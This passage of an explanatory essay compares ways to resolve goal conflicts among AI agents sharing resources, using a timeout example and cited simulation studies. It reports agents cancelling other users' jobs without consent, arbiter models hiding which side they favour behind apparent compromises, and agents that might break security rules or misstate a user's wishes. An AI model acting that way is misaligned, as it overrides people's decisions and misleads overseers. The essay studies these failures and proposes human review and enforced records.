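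This is weak evidence that agents can settle incompatible goals, because Alice's and Bob's goals were compatible. Bob only had to wait, and both changes ended up in the program. In the timeout example, going second doesn't help either agent. A security fix is also unusually easy to rank. Finally, one successful run is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that other runs might negotiate differently.

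In another demonstration, three agents planned a family holiday for Dad, Mom and Kid. Dad's agent aimed for camping on days two and three, while Mom's aimed for a small hotel on day two. They agreed on the hotel for day two and camping for day three, so Dad's agent gave up one day of camping. The family members existed only as prompts, so nobody could object that an agent had given away too much.

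The protocol also misses some conflicts. The coordinator finds overlaps by comparing the resources that agents declare. It would catch the conflict between A and B because both would declare the settings file, but it would miss the one between the halving agents if each declared only the file it writes.

### Five ways to decide

Once agents have found a conflict, something other than their own edits must determine the outcome.

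| Method | Who has authority | What happens to the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Priority set in advance | Whoever ranks the goals | 60 if the payment tests rank first, 30 if the policy does |
| One owner per property | The timeout's owner | The owner chooses, and the other agent can only ask |
| Shared test suite | Whoever writes the tests | Every value fails a test, so someone must add weights or exceptions |
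| Arbiter agent | The arbiter, within limits set by whoever appointed it | The arbiter chooses a value and gives reasons |
| Human decision | A person responsible for both goals | The person can choose a value or change a goal |

### Priority set in advance

A ranking is easy to apply and gives the same answer every time. It can also stop agents from yielding too readily. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single agent that served everyone. In one simulation, a clinic was fully booked, and an agent could get an urgent patient seen only by moving someone's routine appointment. Many agents instead offered the urgent patient a place on a waiting list or a later date.

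The researchers then told the agents to accept only a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to complete the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment in 95.3% of cases with Opus 5, up from 70.5%, and in 91.8% with Sonnet 5, up from 65.3%. Single agents without these instructions achieved 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5.

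A ranking works better if it also specifies what to give up. In another simulation, four users each wanted a code change merged before a release, but there wasn't enough testing capacity for all four. Teams based on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 achieved 81% and 78% of the best plan's value. When the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent began by dropping the lowest-ranked change, both achieved 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone. One user still lost out by design, and these figures come from only five runs of each of three scenarios.

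Rankings work badly when they ignore the merits of each conflict. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) compares a fixed rule based on the agents' numbers with letting language models settle each conflict over goals. With each of the seven models tested, teams finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average when the models decided. Teams using the best two models came within about 0.6 steps of the ideal assignment, which took 13.17 steps. But teams using the two Llama models agreed on an outcome in only 70.7% and 60.6% of conflicts, and they did worse than a simple program with no language model.

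Under a strict ranking, agents may also sacrifice an important goal for a trivial gain in a higher-ranked one. If passing tests always outranks policy, an agent may break a security rule to fix a test that hardly matters. Whoever sets the ranking should therefore also set some limits that no agent may break, however highly its goal ranks.

### One owner per property

Ownership gives one agent, team or person the final say over a setting. Nobody has to rank every goal, but other agents may have to wait for the owner, who may not know or care what they need. If B owns the timeout, it can keep the value at 30 seconds forever without learning why the payment tests fail.

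Paliskara and colleagues found that the decision-maker often hadn't seen the request it overrode. In simulated group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone had sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47% to 67% of runs was it in that agent's context at the time of ordering.

The researchers reran the Claude teams' failures with different safeguards. The table gives the share of reruns that honoured the request.

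| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read all its messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, with notes on each item and acknowledgements from owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Giving one agent sole control made almost no difference, but making sure that agent had read the requests helped considerably. Similarly, a tool for changing a setting that one agent owns could refuse the owner's write until the other agents' objections are in the owner's context.

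Ownership also needs enforcement. In a simulation where researchers' agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually had a higher total score, so an operator who measures only total output could reward agents for overriding other people's decisions.

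### A shared test suite as judge

Tests are quick and consistent, and they settle disputes well when everyone wants the same thing. The 1,000 agents in the experiment Martin describes all worked towards one list of 60 statements, and a grader checked each submitted proof, so no agent needed to argue about whether a proof was good enough.

When tests encode incompatible goals, a suite that requires every test to pass rejects every possible timeout. It may also block unrelated changes, because the program fails the suite whatever the timeout is. To choose a timeout, someone has to rank the goals by weighting the tests or allowing one to fail.

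Whoever chooses the measures can therefore choose the winner, as the Rust agent understood. A speed test favours Rust, while a count of the company's developers who could maintain the code might favour TypeScript. The people affected should agree on the measures before any agent knows its score, and the agents shouldn't be able to change the measures.

### An arbiter agent

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends either explicit priority rules or an agent whose only job is to settle conflicts. Such an agent can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw, but it requires extra model calls. In another MPAC demonstration, two agents disputed each other's plans, and a third Claude agent, prompted to act as a judge, issued a binding ruling. The demonstration shows that the protocol can deliver a ruling, but it doesn't show whether the ruling was good.

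Better evidence comes from the shared computing budget, which was too small for everyone's jobs. Without a lead, teams based on Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent that served everyone. Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which helped Claude teams of every size. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent, though the largest teams did not. An arbiter seems to work best when it has no stake in the outcome and a clear standard to apply.

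Arbiters can also hide the choice they make. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. They asked the models whether the roles were compatible, and compared the answers with what the models wrote while doing an ordinary task.

| Response | Asked directly | During a task |
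|---|---|---|
| States that the two roles can't both be satisfied | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions a tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions no conflict | 4% | 50% |

In 45% of the task responses, the model followed one role. Another 30% looked like compromises, but 35% of those leaned towards one side. When the roles were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the apparent compromises favoured the buyer. The exact rates may not apply to an arbiter, because these models were playing both roles rather than judging between other agents, and another model scored the answers. But an operator can guard against the same fault by first asking the arbiter whether both goals can be met. Ordinary code can then reject any ruling that doesn't name the goal it leaves unmet.

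Jlassi and colleagues kept language models out of their conflict-resolution software, partly because a model's judgment can change with the order or length of the answers it compares. The software ignores how confident agents say they are. It gives full weight to verified input from a user, but a weight of only 0.30 to an agent's unsupported claim. A similar check could expose an agent that wrongly claims its user insists on 60 seconds. The check can't determine whether the payment tests matter more than the policy, because that isn't a question of fact.

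### A human decision

A person responsible for both goals can choose one over the other, but they can also find out why the policy limits timeouts to 30 seconds, grant an exception, or have someone make the payment tests faster. Waiting for that person causes a delay. If the conflict starts on a Friday evening, the timeout may stay at the fallback value until Monday, with two tests failing.

Sometimes no one person has the authority to settle a conflict. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), which concerns agents on power grids, lists fragmented authority and misaligned goals as separate recurring causes of conflict. Owners from different organisations need to agree on who will settle disputes before a conflict begins, because each may object to the other's choice once it has begun.

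Human decisions also fail when the person sees only one side or approves a recommendation without reading it. Each agent may describe the dispute in terms of its own task, so the report to that person should come from the software that stopped the exchange. The report should also list any other settings that might change. If each case takes ten minutes, one person can settle at most 48 in an eight-hour day, so an arbiter could handle minor, reversible disputes under a published rule. People should still decide cases that involve safety, irreversible actions or dropping a user's instructions.

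### Making a decision last

Suppose a manager allows a 60-second timeout for payments, but the agents' instructions don't change. Agent B starts its next run with no memory of the decision, finds a policy violation and restores the 30-second limit. If the software blocks that write, B will keep trying, up to 72 times a day on its twenty-minute schedule.

The decision lasts only if it changes what B accepts. The manager should add the exception to the policy that B's check reads. B then accepts payment timeouts up to 60 seconds, and A accepts 60 or more, so neither changes a 60-second timeout. A new agent that uses the same check will also accept that value, even if it has no record of the dispute.

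A written record should accompany the change:

- the setting and its agreed value;
- both original goals, and the one that changed or remains unmet;
- who decided, with what authority and for what reasons;
- what would justify another decision, such as a faster payment service.

A short note beside the setting can point to this record, but notes alone aren't enough. Paliskara and colleagues put rules against overriding other users into an instruction file in the agents' context. This improved the results of Claude teams, but overrides continued. Ordinary code should therefore refuse any write that breaks the recorded decision, and agents should not be able to edit the record themselves.

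A decision can also remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The record can store fingerprints of both agents' instructions, so that a change to either prompts a review. It can also have a review date, but on that date the software should alert a person rather than cancel the exception. If it cancelled the exception, B would restore 30 and the revert war would resume.

### Settling the retry timeout

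Changing a second setting can sometimes settle a dispute without giving up either goal. In the harder version of the retry example, agent A limits total retry time to 30 seconds, and agent B needs T, the time allowed for each retry, to be at least 15 seconds. With three retries, no value of T meets both goals.

Suppose T was 10 before the dispute. B raised it to 20, A lowered it to 5, and they repeated this until the automatic stop took effect. The software restores 10, freezes both T and the number of retries, and sends the following report to the program's owner:

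| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Total retry time of at most 30 seconds | At least 15 seconds per retry |
| With three retries of 10 seconds | Met, at 30 seconds | Not met |
| With three retries of 15 seconds | Not met, at 45 seconds | Met |

The report also includes the question of whether the number of retries may change. With n retries, meeting both goals requires 15 ≤ T ≤ 30/n. No value of T works with three retries, only 15 works with two, and any value from 15 to 30 works with one.

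Neither agent should make this choice alone, because more requests fail when there are fewer retries. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of failing, one request in 10,000 fails on the first attempt and all three retries. With two retries, one in 1,000 fails, and with one retry, one in 100 fails. The owner decides that one in 1,000 is acceptable and chooses two retries of 15 seconds.

The software must make both changes before it lifts the freeze. If it raised only T, the total would be 45 seconds and A would reduce T to 5. If it reduced only the retries, T would still be 10, so B would raise it to 20, and A would reject the resulting total of 40 seconds.

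The owner also changes the agents' repair rules, instructing both to restore two retries of 15 seconds if either setting changes. Under the old rules, if someone later set T to 12, B would raise it to 20, A would reduce it to 5, and the exchange would start again. When the freeze ends, A finds a total of 30 seconds, B finds 15 seconds per retry, and neither edits the file.
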